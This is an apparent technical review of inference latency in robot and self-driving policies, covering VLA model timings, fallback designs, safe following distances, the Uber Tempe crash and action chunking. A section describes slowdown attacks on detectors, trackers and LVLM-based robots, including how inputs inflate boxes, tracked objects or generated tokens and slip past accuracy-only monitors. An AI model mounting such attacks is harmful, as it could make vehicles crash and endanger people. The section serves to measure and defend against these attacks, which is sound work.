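Engineers choose the number of refinement steps in advance, so it doesn't change from one image to the next. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting stops writing only when it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Its running time therefore depends on the camera image. In two models of this kind, reasoning took about 91% of the running time.

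Sharing an accelerator and batching requests both add waiting time, as on the shared server described earlier. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that the VLA model π₀.₅ takes 127.2 ms on a Jetson Thor to produce one action chunk and 267.0 ms to produce 20 in a batch.

Memory causes delays that are harder to predict. The time to fetch a value depends on whether it is already in a fast cache and on what other programs are fetching. The Jetson Thor's GPU and main processor share memory, and the speed of that memory limits how fast many VLA models generate actions. A program that never uses the GPU can therefore still slow the network. *MultiVic* (2025) describes GPU timing as unpredictable because of the GPU's execution model and this kind of interference, and proposes a multi-core processor designed for predictable inference.

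Processors also reduce their clock speed when they get too hot, so the same computation may take longer after an hour in the sun than on a test bench. Xu and colleagues generally limited the timed runs of each model to 90 s, which is enough to compare models but too short to reveal slow overheating.

### Microseconds on a microcontroller

Most of these causes disappear when the network is small enough. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each to balance a pole on a cart or fly a quadrotor. Their forty policies took 10 to 259 microseconds per inference on a 128 MHz microcontroller. The slowest used 2.6% of the control period at 100 Hz.

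The researchers timed 1,000 inferences for each network they benchmarked, and the standard deviation was always below 24 nanoseconds, or fewer than four processor cycles. The timing varies so little because the networks perform the same operations in the same order each time, with no branches that depend on the data. They also fit into 7.5 kilobytes of the chip's own memory.

These figures are still measurements, and a standard deviation does not bound the running time. But a program with only one path is well suited to worst-case analysis, because an engineer could add up the instruction times and allow for interruptions by the operating system.

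The policies also take few inputs, four numbers for the cart and twelve for the quadrotor, including positions, speeds and angles. A car would need another program to extract such numbers from camera images, and that program would probably be much larger and less regular.

Predictable timing also doesn't make a policy safe. Cao and colleagues accepted a policy only if simulations showed, with 99% confidence, that it would fail in at most 1% of cases. One type of policy added the network's output to that of a conventional controller. It passed this check for the quadrotor at every network size, but the policy they selected for the real quadrotor crashed at both 50 and 100 Hz. The conventional controller relied on a model that didn't match the real machine closely enough. A network without the added controller completed the course.

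### Calculated and measured times for one family of models

π₀ and its successor π₀.₅ are VLA models with billions of parameters. Published latencies for them range from 3 ms to 781 ms, partly because some are calculations and others are measurements.

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculate the latency of π₀ without running it. For each operation they use the larger of two times:

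time = max(arithmetic operations / peak computing speed, bytes moved / peak memory speed).

Adding up these times gives a best case, because it assumes that the hardware reaches its theoretical peak on every operation. The total can show that a computer is too slow, but guaranteeing a deadline requires an upper bound on the running time. With software tuned for the RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, π₀ ran fairly close to the calculated times. It took 20.0 ms with one camera, compared with a calculated 14.7 ms, and 36.8 ms with three cameras, compared with 30.4 ms.

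Ordinary software is much slower. *Faster and Better?* (2026) measured an average of 313.73 ms for π₀.₅ on the same type of card, using PyTorch without compiling the model first.

| Model | Computer | Calculated best case (ms) | Measured (ms) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | B100 data-centre GPU | 3.2 | | Jiang and colleagues |
| π₀ | RTX 4090 | 31.1 | | Jiang and colleagues |
| π₀ | Jetson Thor | 52.6 | | Jiang and colleagues |
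| π₀.₅ | Jetson Thor | | 127.2 | *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* |
| π₀.₅ | Jetson Orin | | 310.4 | *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* |
| π₀.₅ | RTX 4090 | | 313.7 | *Faster and Better?* |
| π₀.₅ | Jetson Thor | | 405 | Xu and colleagues |
| π₀.₅ | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 | | 781 | Xu and colleagues |

The calculations and measurements in the table are for different models, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much the calculations underestimate running time. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) gives both figures for one model on one graphics card, with a calculated minimum of 108 ms and a measured median of 225 ms.

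The two measurements for π₀.₅ on a Jetson Thor differ by a factor of three, so hardware alone doesn't determine the latency. Xu and colleagues made their version 7.2 times faster, from 405 ms to about 56 ms, by compiling the model, combining operations that had run separately, and storing the weights at lower precision. However, Cao and colleagues point out that compressing a network after verification invalidates the safety guarantee, because the compressed network may choose different actions.

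Mistaking a calculated latency for a measured one can cause a large error in the timing model. Agouzoul converts the calculated 52.6 ms for a Jetson Thor into a delay of two control steps at 50 Hz. The measured 405 ms would be 20 steps. The car in the running example has an end-to-end latency limit of 0.3 s, so 52.6 ms would be well within that limit and 405 ms would exceed it.

A slow model can still have a fairly steady running time. In the 405 ms test, 90% of the runs took between 392 and 426 ms. An engineer could plan for this delay more easily than for one that is usually 100 ms but occasionally a second.

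### Inputs that slow a model down

Attackers can also cause slow runs. In the attacks that Gu and colleagues survey, an input of ordinary size usually makes some stage of the system process far more items, such as candidate boxes, tracked objects or tokens, than normal. Later stages may discard the extra items and leave the final answer unchanged, in which case a monitor that checks only the answer's accuracy doesn't detect the attack.

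Some inputs increased the latency and energy use of language models about thirtyfold, and the response time of one online translator rose from 1 ms to 6 s. Effects on image classifiers were smaller. A later study found an increase in energy use of at most about 3% and couldn't reproduce the original results.

One attack on an object detector raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the end-to-end latency from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. Under this attack, the detector kept only 18% of its original detections. A milder version preserved 64% of them and raised the latency to 24.0 ms.

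Trackers are more vulnerable because false objects can persist from one frame to the next. In tests on a Jetson Orin, an attack called SlowTrack raised the average number of tracked objects from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms. In a driving simulator, the car crashed in about 95% of runs under this attack, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks.

Robots that use vision-language models face a similar risk, because their response time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text they generate. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, slowed three such models by a factor of up to 6.96 on images of road scenes. In a physical test, the factor reached 4.74.

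Evidence also suggests that some attacks are less practical than they look. Gu and colleagues discuss an independent evaluation of four attacks on object detectors that covered 15 detector models and seven types of hardware. The attacks didn't transfer from one detector version or size to another, so an attacker would have to know exactly which one the car uses. The evaluators also calculated that non-maximum suppression on a GPU couldn't exceed a limit of 100 to 500 ms, because the detectors don't produce enough boxes. They based this on timings with artificial boxes and didn't run every attack on every type of hardware.

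### When a slower model becomes a failed system

A stage can become many times slower without making the car late. Suppose that the stages run one after another, the normal end-to-end latency is T, and one stage accounts for a fraction f of it. If that stage becomes A times slower, Gu and colleagues calculate the new latency as

T × (1 + f(A − 1)).

It exceeds a limit D if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

The car's limit is 0.3 s. If its normal latency is 0.15 s, it has 0.15 s of slack, the time left between finishing and the deadline. A tracker that accounts for 10% of the latency would have to take more than 11 times as long as normal before the car missed the limit. A policy network that accounts for half of the latency would have to take just over 3 times as long. If the normal latency is 0.25 s, these factors drop to 3 and 1.4.

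On average, the SlowTrack attack slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 453.8 but the whole camera system by only 28.4. These averages fit the formula if tracking normally takes about 6% of the system's running time. Running stages in parallel can reduce the effect further, because a delay makes the output late only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when the output is ready.

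The attacked stage may also have an upper bound. An attacker can't make a model generate more tokens than its configured limit allows, so if the system meets its deadline at that limit, the attack can't cause a miss through token generation. However, if the limit cuts the output short, the system may receive an answer that is on time but incomplete.

Some delays outlast the input that caused them, because false objects stay in the tracker's memory and unfinished requests build up in queues. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of consecutive misses and the recovery time as well as the longest delay. In one study, an attack made devices send more of their inputs to a shared cloud server, and demand rose by a factor of 2.16. Because the server was close to capacity, the 99th-percentile latency for other users rose by a factor of between 2.3 and 12.8.

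The consequences of a missed deadline also depend on the fallback, the action the system takes when a result is late. If the car continues with its last command, it may hit the obstacle. If it stops safely instead, the attacker has prevented it from driving but hasn't caused a collision.

### Limiting the work

A natural defence is a work budget, a fixed limit on the number of items a stage may process. It helps even if an attack goes undetected, and also when the road is unusually busy. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the items entering a stage, from emission caps, which limit the results leaving it.

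Ultralytics, a popular software package for object detection, for example, allows at most 300 detections per image by default, but applies this limit only after non-maximum suppression has finished. When the independent evaluators lowered the limit to 10, the number of detections under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. This drop doesn't show that suppression ran faster, because it had already processed all the candidate boxes before the limit was applied.

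Capping the number of candidates passed to suppression limits the work it has to do. The detector YOLOv5 passes on at most 25,000 candidates, and the later YOLOv8 at most 8,000. When suppression runs on an ordinary processor, attacks can delay YOLOv5 until it reaches a 2 s threshold, but the delay for YOLOv8 stays below 500 ms.

The emission cap still helps the tracker by reducing the detections it receives per frame, but objects from earlier frames continue to accumulate. TrackShield, a defence inside the tracker, limits the number of objects and detections before the tracker compares them. Under the SlowTrack attack, these caps alone reduced the tracking time from 140 to 12.6 ms. With two further measures, including removing objects that were probably false, it dropped to 6.3 ms, and the share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%.

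TrackShield doesn't restore the tracker's accuracy, and it doesn't limit work done before its caps apply. In a test with another tracker, an earlier step that compared the appearance of objects took 10.85 of the 10.94 s. Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to bound the workload an attacker can impose through a complete system.

When a policy generates its output token by token, limiting the number of tokens also limits the computation, because each token requires one pass through the network. But the limit must be high enough for a useful answer. At 20 to 52 ms per token, the car's 0.3 s would allow between 5 and 15 tokens, even if every other step took no time, and VLA-0 needs 208 tokens.

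Any cap can also discard something important. One limit on detections almost eliminated the slowdown from an attack but kept only 42% of the detections in normal images. If the discarded detections include the obstacle ahead, the car won't brake for it, even if the computation finishes on time.

A cap on the number of items must be combined with timing bounds to give a limit in milliseconds. If a stage has a fixed time of at most c₀ and each of at most K items adds no more than c, its worst-case execution time is at most c₀ + Kc. On a simple microcontroller, an engineer can derive c₀ and c from the instructions. On a GPU with shared memory, the engineer may know K for certain but have only measurements of c₀ and c.

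A timer can limit the wait by abandoning a computation that takes too long. The timer and the code that responds to it can run on a small processor with a proven worst-case execution time, even if the network can't. That code can then detect by a fixed time whether there is a new command, but the car still needs a safe action when there isn't one.

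## What happens when a driving policy's output arrives late?

When a new output is late, the brakes and steering still need a command. The simplest design, command hold, repeats the last command. If the policy outputs a plan, meaning a series of positions for the next few seconds, the car can use plan tracking instead. The low-level controller keeps following the last plan and uses fresh measurements of the car's position and speed to stay on it.

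Huang and colleagues tested both designs in simulation and on a real vehicle. Many current driving models are slow enough that the choice between them matters. On an idle workstation GPU, older driving networks took 63 to 85 ms per plan, while VLA models and world models, which also predict how the scene will develop, took 0.49 to 4.1 s. The slow group includes the models with the highest benchmark scores.

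### Repeating the last command

In the driving simulator CARLA, Huang and colleagues gave each model 500 ms per output. If an output took longer, the simulation discarded it and repeated the last on-time command. SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives very well in CARLA without a time limit, has a median inference time of 598 ms, so more than half of its outputs were late.

| Simulated town | Routes with a collision, no limit | Routes with a collision, 500 ms limit | Route length covered, no limit | Route length covered, 500 ms limit |
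|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town03, clear | 7% | 80% | 84% | 48% |
| Town12, fog | 27% | 90% | 88% | 58% |
| Town13, clear | 0% | 80% | 100% | 48% |

TCP, an older network that takes 63 ms, covered as much of its routes as before. ORION, a VLA model that takes about 1.02 s, missed the limit on all 36,000 outputs. The simulated car brakes until a first command arrives on time, so ORION never left the start and had no collisions. SimLingo also stood still and had no collisions when the limit was 200 ms. SimLingo would therefore seem safer under the stricter limit if only collisions were counted.

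The test is harsher than some real designs because it discards late outputs. A car that applied each command as soon as it was ready would also act on old information, but it would receive every command.

### Why an old image does less harm than an old command

In a second test, Huang and colleagues froze the camera images at random for up to 1 or 3 s. The models kept planning at every step with the car's current speed and position, and the controller kept tracking the newest plan. SimLingo still had no collisions. The collision rate stayed at 40% for UniAD, another driving network, and rose from 27% to 30% for a third, VAD. TCP's rate rose from 7% to 10% with the shorter freezes and to 20% with the longer ones, a difference of only one or two runs.

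A held command is worse because nothing corrects it. Suppose the car in the running example rounds a bend with a radius of 100 m at 15 m/s, and the road then straightens. If the steering command is held for another 0.5 s, the car travels 7.5 m further along the old curve and ends up about 0.28 m off its line, pointing 4.3° away from the road. A plan made before the end of the bend can already include the straight section, and a controller that receives the car's current position can follow that plan.

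The error from a held command also grows faster than the delay. If a held acceleration is wrong by Δa for a time T, the car's position is wrong by

½ Δa T².

An acceleration error of 1 m/s² shifts the car by 0.125 m after half a second and by 2 m after two seconds. Huang and colleagues show that when a controller tracks the model's plan, the added risk is at most proportional to how much the plan would have changed during the delay. This holds only if the controller shrinks errors instead of amplifying them. On recorded turns, one model's plan changed by an average of 1.36 m in 500 ms, measured at the point that moved most.

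Plan tracking can't make the car react to anything missing from the plan. If the image freezes for 1 s just before an obstacle appears, the car in the running example travels 15 m before it can detect the obstacle, but it has only 6.25 m to spare. Collision rates in the freezing test may have been low partly because freezes seldom coincided with a new hazard.

The two tests also disturbed the models at different rates, which must account for some of the difference between the results. Each camera had a 1% chance of freezing at every step, and freezes lasted 11 or 31 steps on average, so its image was frozen roughly a tenth or a quarter of the time. SimLingo's commands were late more than half the time.

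Switching to plan tracking also takes more than passing late plans to an existing controller. Huang and colleagues tried this in three ways, and all failed. One version didn't run, another stalled after 4% of its first route, and the third covered 7% of the route length and collided on every route. The controller assumed that each plan started at the car's current position. By the time a late plan arrived, its first points lay behind the car, so the path folded back on itself.

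### From the laboratory to a van

The real vehicle was a full-size electric van with the same model of GPU as the laboratory workstation. Its controller needs a command every 10 ms. None of the camera-based models can produce commands that quickly, so they produce plans for the controller to track. Huang and colleagues set a deadline of 1.2 s for each new plan, measured from the capture of the newest image used to make it. A model passed if its 95th-percentile end-to-end latency was within the deadline.

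On identical GPUs, ReCogDrive, a VLA model, had a median inference time of 0.51 s in the laboratory and 0.63 s on the van with no other program using the GPU. With the van's standard software running, the median rose to 1.33 s. Most of the increase came from three display tools that took up processor time, and closing them reduced the median to 0.74 s. Three of the five models tested had median inference times above 1.2 s with the standard software running.

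End-to-end latency was even longer. The table lists median inference times, 95th-percentile end-to-end latencies measured with the van parked, and results from later test drives.

| Model | Benchmark score | Inference in the laboratory (s) | Inference on the van (s) | End-to-end latency (s) | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | | | 0.11 | 0.88 | 5 of 5 |
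| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.3 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 4 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.204 | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVA | 91.2 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.58 | 0 of 5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | | 0.96 | 1.62 | 2.10 | not driven |

LTF, one of the older networks, combines three camera views. Most of its latency comes from waiting for the last of the three images, and very little comes from inference. DriveVA, a world model, takes 1.03 s for inference and about 0.46 s to convert images and publish the plan.

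DriveVA also accepts images only every 0.5 s, so it starts a new plan every 1.5 s. A plan is about 1.5 s old when it arrives and 3 s old when the next one replaces it. This fits the median observation staleness of 2.26 s that Huang and colleagues measured while driving.

They used DriveVA to compare the two designs on the road at up to 1.5 m/s, with a safety driver ready to take over. The driver took over three times in 6.1 minutes under plan tracking and four times in 7.4 minutes under command hold, which is almost the same rate. A rater who didn't know which controller was active attributed one of the seven takeovers to a stale command, and it happened under command hold. This is consistent with the simulation, but a single takeover is very weak evidence.

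### Which models finished the route

The test drives in the table covered a 143 m route with a straight section and a right turn, at up to 4 m/s. A trip ended if the safety driver took over, except to brake at the finish. The three models that met the 1.2 s deadline each completed at least four of five trips. ReCogDrive and DriveVA, which had the highest benchmark scores, missed the deadline and completed none.

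This agreement between the deadline and the results is weaker than it looks. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by 4 ms, during which the van moves 1.6 cm. Huang and colleagues accept that such a small overrun can't explain five failed trips. They then tested the effect of latency more directly by delaying LTF's finished plans.

| Added delay (s) | Median observation staleness (s) | Steering speed, 95th percentile (degrees/s) | Trips completed |
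|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 27 | 3 of 3 |
| 1.0 | 2.34 | 40 | 3 of 3 |
| 2.0 | 3.88 | 80 | 0 of 2 |

With 1 s of added delay, the steering became jerky but the van finished every trip. With 2 s, it swung from side to side until the safety driver took over. Each plan covers only 4 s, after which the controller holds the last command. In the 2 s runs, the plan had expired 44% of the time, so the controller was often holding an old command instead of following a plan.

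The 1.2 s deadline was therefore conservative at 4 m/s on this route. Latency also may not fully explain DriveVA's result, because LTF with 1 s added acted on images at least as old as DriveVA's and still finished. DriveVA's plans may have been less accurate or become outdated sooner. DriveVA also had only the front camera, although DriveVLA-W0 completed four trips with the same view.

The test route had the van follow a road, and the experiment didn't include emergency stops. At higher speeds, 1.2 s can be far too long. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 18 m in that time and needs almost 37 m to stop, so the car in the running example would hit its obstacle.

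### Braking from a remote computer

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a remote computer could respond sooner than one in the vehicle during emergency braking. In the CARLA simulator, a car, a truck and a motorbike drove towards a stationary obstacle at 20, 40 and 60 mph (about 9, 18 and 27 m/s). A camera took ten images a second, and an object detector ran either on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer suitable for vehicles, or on a server with a faster GPU. The vehicle kept local control of its brakes.

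The server stood in for a cloud data centre, so the researchers added network delays they had measured by sending images over Wi-Fi and 5G to a data centre in Los Angeles. The median round trip was 22 ms.

Each computer ran the most accurate version of the detector that could process an image within 100 ms, the time between two images. The Jetson ran a medium-sized version in 95 ms. The server ran the largest version in 29 ms, and the remote system needed about 51 ms in total, including the network. Vehicles braked earlier with the remote system and stopped further from the obstacle. At 40 and 60 mph, vehicles using the Jetson often stopped in or near the zone marked as unsafe.

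Most of this advantage came from better detection. Responding 44 ms sooner saves about 1.2 m at 60 mph, but the larger detector recognised the obstacle almost 20 m earlier. The Jetson could run the same large detector in 126 ms, but the 100 ms limit, which came only from the camera's frame rate, ruled this out. Without that limit, the Jetson would have to skip some images but might still recover much of the lost distance.

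Sharma and colleagues also give a formula for when the remote computer is faster. If images arrive at a rate F and each takes a time τ to process, they estimate the average time including queueing as

τ / (1 − Fτ).

This gives 1.9 s for the Jetson and 0.04 s for the server, so the server would be faster even with a network delay of 1.8 s. However, the formula assumes that arrival and processing times vary at random, whereas a camera delivers images at regular intervals. If each image takes a steady 95 ms, the Jetson finishes it before the next arrives and no queue forms. Based on the measured times, the server is faster only if the network delay is less than about 66 ms, the difference between 95 and 29 ms.

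The experiment with slower networks fits this smaller figure. With round trips of 55 to 65 ms, the remote system took 84 to 94 ms and lost nearly all its speed advantage. It detected the obstacle at the same point as before, but the truck at 60 mph braked too late and entered the unsafe zone. With the slowest 1% of network delays, heavy vehicles braked unsafely even at 40 mph. When other programs shared the server's GPU, the remote system again failed at 60 mph, while the Jetson failed at both 40 and 60 mph.

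The case for remote inference is therefore reasonable at low speeds, especially when a small onboard computer could only run a weaker detector. At high speeds, safety depends on rare network delays.

### A following distance with latency inside it

A car can also allow for a slow response by keeping more distance. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, defines a safe following distance that depends on a response time, ρ (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*).

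They consider the worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. For ρ seconds, the car behind accelerates as hard as it is allowed to. It then brakes at no less than a fixed minimum rate until it stops. With v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_rear) − v_f² / (2 a_front),

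or zero if this is negative. Here a_acc is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, a_rear is its minimum braking rate afterwards, and a_front is the front car's greatest braking rate. The first two terms give the distance covered during the response, and the third gives the braking distance from the higher speed. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

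Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 6 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². A response time of 0.4 s matches the deadline in the running example, and 1.2 s matches the deadline on the van.

| Distance (m) | ρ = 0.4 s | ρ = 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Covered during the response | 6.2 | 19.4 |
| Covered while braking | 20.8 | 25.2 |
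| Covered by the front car | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Smallest safe gap | 12.9 | 30.6 |

The extra 0.8 s adds 17.7 m to the gap, although the car would cover only 12 m in that time at a steady speed. The other 5.7 m comes from the acceleration, which adds distance during the response and lengthens the braking distance. RSS therefore covers the case where a late output leaves an acceleration command in force, which a simple braking calculation leaves out. For a stationary obstacle, v_f is zero and the safe distance at ρ = 0.4 s is about 27 m. The 25 m in the running example is enough only if the car doesn't accelerate during those 0.4 s.

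For ρ seconds after the gap becomes unsafe, the car may do anything except exceed the acceleration limit. It must then brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that follows this rule provably never hits the car in front, because by definition the gap was still just large enough for this response when it became unsafe.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind these rules, explains that no real car could follow them if they left out the response time, since every car needs some time to start braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, describes the same worst-case assumption for cars approaching each other, where both may speed up during the response time before they brake.

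For a learned policy, ρ has to cover the whole time from when the gap becomes unsafe until the car brakes, including the wait for the next image. If engineers set ρ to 0.4 s by counting only inference time, but the real response takes 1.2 s, the car follows at 12.9 m when it needs 30.6 m. A larger ρ avoids this error but requires longer gaps, which other drivers may fill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set reasonable values for such parameters, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

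### A delay added on purpose

Engineers sometimes make a system wait even though its output is ready. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes such a delay in its 2019 report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

The car's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then began "action suppression", holding back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

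| Time before impact | Speed (m/s) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 19.9 to 19.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 | The software predicts a bicycle in the car's path, and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
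| 0.02 s | 17.4 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. She was supposed to be the main protection in an emergency, but the car didn't alert her when the suppression began. It alerted her 0.2 s before impact, too late for any human driver to brake. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the data don't show whether the planned slowdown had started before she took the wheel.

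Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the one-second suppression began and less than 4 m away when it ended. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of that second would have cut the impact speed from 17.4 to about 8 m/s, though it would not have stopped the car in time.

In that calculation, the brakes reach 7 m/s² immediately. But the software limited how fast braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 s, longer than the time left. Even without the suppression, the car would have been travelling at about 15.5 m/s on impact. The limit was therefore almost as harmful as the deliberate wait.

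The software had also lost much more time earlier. It first detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact but didn't predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 s before. The software discarded the record of her movement each time it changed her classification, and it didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A measurement of inference latency wouldn't show this delay, because the software kept producing outputs throughout. The effect of a requirement to brake within 0.4 s of "detection" would depend on which of these moments counted as the detection.

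The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are likely, but criticised Uber for combining it with other choices. After the suppression, the software applied its maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision, never to make the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because that system's radar could interfere with Uber's.

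After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression in stages and then removed it. It raised the limit on braking jerk from 5 to 20 m/s³, so the car could reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 s, and it allowed emergency braking even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The result therefore doesn't show how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at the 45 mph it had been allowed in Tempe.

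## What happens when a policy commits to several actions at once?

A policy that needs 100 ms to compute an action can't supply a new one every 50 ms if it computes them one at a time. Many VLA models avoid this problem by producing an action chunk, a sequence of future actions, in each inference call. Chunks save computation and make the motion more consistent, because the model plans the actions together. But the robot carries out the later actions of a chunk without taking new images into account.

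Three numbers describe the timing. K is the number of actions in a chunk. The execution horizon, H, is the number of actions the robot executes before a newer chunk takes over. L is the end-to-end latency in control steps.

### Three ways to run a chunk

Wen and colleagues compare three ways of combining inference and movement. In synchronous execution, the robot executes H actions, takes a new observation, and holds its position while the model computes the next chunk.

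In lazy asynchronous execution, the robot keeps moving during inference. It requests the next chunk when L actions remain in the current one, so the new chunk arrives just as the robot finishes the old one. The model planned the first L actions of the new chunk for the time that inference took, so they are already out of date. The robot skips them and executes the next H actions.

In continuous asynchronous execution, each inference starts as soon as the previous one finishes, so a new chunk arrives every L steps. The robot skips the chunk's first L actions and executes the next L, which makes H equal to L.

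Suppose a control step lasts 50 ms, the latency is 100 ms (L = 2), and H is 5 in the synchronous and lazy modes. Synchronous execution then needs about 3 inferences a second, lazy execution 4, and continuous execution 10. A server shared by many robots may not have enough capacity for continuous execution.

The pause in synchronous execution is safe only if stopping is safe. A robot arm above a table of stationary objects can wait, but a car travelling at 15 m/s can't hold its position for 100 ms, and an arm that stops in the path of a moving object may be hit.

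### Average staleness and worst-case reaction

In synchronous execution, the observation is L steps old when the first action of a chunk starts and L + H − 1 steps old when the last one starts, so the average observation staleness is L + (H − 1)/2 steps. Lazy execution has the same average because its observations are the same ages when its actions start. In continuous execution, the ages range from L to 2L − 1 steps, with an average of (3L − 1)/2.

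A deadline depends on the longest reaction time, which again occurs when a hazard appears just after an observation. In synchronous execution, the current inference takes L steps, the robot executes H actions that don't account for the hazard, and the next inference takes another L steps, for a total of H + 2L. In lazy execution, observations are H steps apart, so the total is H + L. In continuous execution, observations are L steps apart, so the total is 2L.

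| Mode | Average staleness (steps) | Worst-case reaction (steps) | Average staleness in the example (ms) | Worst-case reaction in the example (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | L + (H − 1)/2 | H + 2L | 200 | 450 |
| Lazy asynchronous | L + (H − 1)/2 | H + L | 200 | 350 |
| Continuous asynchronous | (3L − 1)/2 | 2L | 125 | 200 |

The synchronous mode misses a 400 ms deadline even though its average staleness is only 200 ms. The average covers only the moments when an action starts, so it leaves out the pauses. With a reaction time of 450 ms, the car in the running example would take 25.5 m to stop, half a metre too long.

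*FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same worst cases and adds that, if hazards appear at random moments, reaction times are spread evenly between the latency and the worst case. In the example, synchronous reactions range from 100 to 450 ms, so about one hazard in seven would get a response after the deadline. A short test could easily miss these late responses. The paper also notes that switching from synchronous to asynchronous execution shortens the average reaction time by only half the latency.

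The formula for the continuous mode also lowers the limit on the car's latency. The earlier limit of 0.3 s assumed that the car starts processing a new image every 0.1 s, even while it is still working on previous ones. If its computer runs only one inference at a time, the worst-case reaction time is 2L, so the latency can be at most 0.2 s. With a latency of 0.3 s, the car could take 0.6 s to react and need 27.75 m to stop.

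The pauses in synchronous execution can be an advantage for a robot arm. Suppose someone reaches into the arm's path just after an observation. In synchronous execution, the arm can't respond for 450 ms, but it stands still for 200 ms of that time and moves for only 250 ms. In lazy execution, it can respond after 350 ms but moves the whole time. Continuous execution is best at this latency, with 200 ms of movement before the arm can respond. If the latency rises to 250 ms, though, the arm moves for 500 ms in continuous execution and still only 250 ms in synchronous execution. The pauses don't help if the hazard is an object moving towards the arm.

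### Latency and moving targets

To measure how latency affects success, Wen and colleagues modified LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, so that the target moves around a closed path at constant speed. A robot arm has to drop a package into a moving basket, set a bowl down on a moving plate, grasp a bowl carried by a moving cabinet, or open a drawer in a moving cabinet. They tested the VLA models π₀.₅, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 with H = 5 at 20 Hz, latencies from 0 to 250 ms, and target speeds from 0.001 to 0.2 m/s. They calculated each success rate from 200 attempts. Pauses didn't count toward the time limit, so the robot didn't fail merely because it had to wait.

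The fall from 71.5% to 40.5% mentioned earlier is for π₀.₅ setting down the bowl in synchronous mode. To succeed, it must place the bowl's centre within 3 cm of the plate's centre. The smaller fall, to 74%, is for grasping. When the target barely moved, even 200 ms of latency changed success by only a few percentage points on any task.

Pauses can also make the arm too slow to keep up with a moving target. The models learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, and π₀.₅ moves the hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target is. In the basket task with 200 ms of latency, the pauses reduced its average approach speed by 34%, and the arm fell behind the basket.

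Wen and colleagues found that latency affects success much as a faster target does. They multiply the target's speed by

λ = 1 + a (s − s₀)/s₀ + b I/H

and look up the success rate measured at that speed without latency. Here s is the average staleness, s₀ is its value without latency, and I is the number of steps the robot pauses per chunk. The constants a and b describe how sensitive a model is to staleness and pauses on a given task. For π₀.₅ setting down the bowl, they are 0.33 and 0.32. A latency of 100 ms in synchronous mode doubles the staleness from 2 to 4 steps and adds a pause of 2 steps, so λ is about 1.46. A plate moving at 0.1 m/s is then as difficult as one moving at 0.146 m/s without latency. For grasping, λ is about 1.26.

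The typical error was 5.7 percentage points for π₀.₅ and 7.8 for MolmoAct2 at latencies left out of the fit. The method works poorly for GR00T N1.7, which often failed with almost stationary targets when their starting positions changed.

### Where asynchronous execution helps

Asynchronous execution helped most where pauses were the main problem. In the basket task, with a target speed of 0.1 m/s and a latency of 200 ms, switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised π₀.₅'s success from 48.5% to 81.5% and MolmoAct2's from 57% to 92%. The two modes have the same average staleness, so most of the gain must come from removing the pauses. GR00T N1.7 improved only from 30% to 32%.

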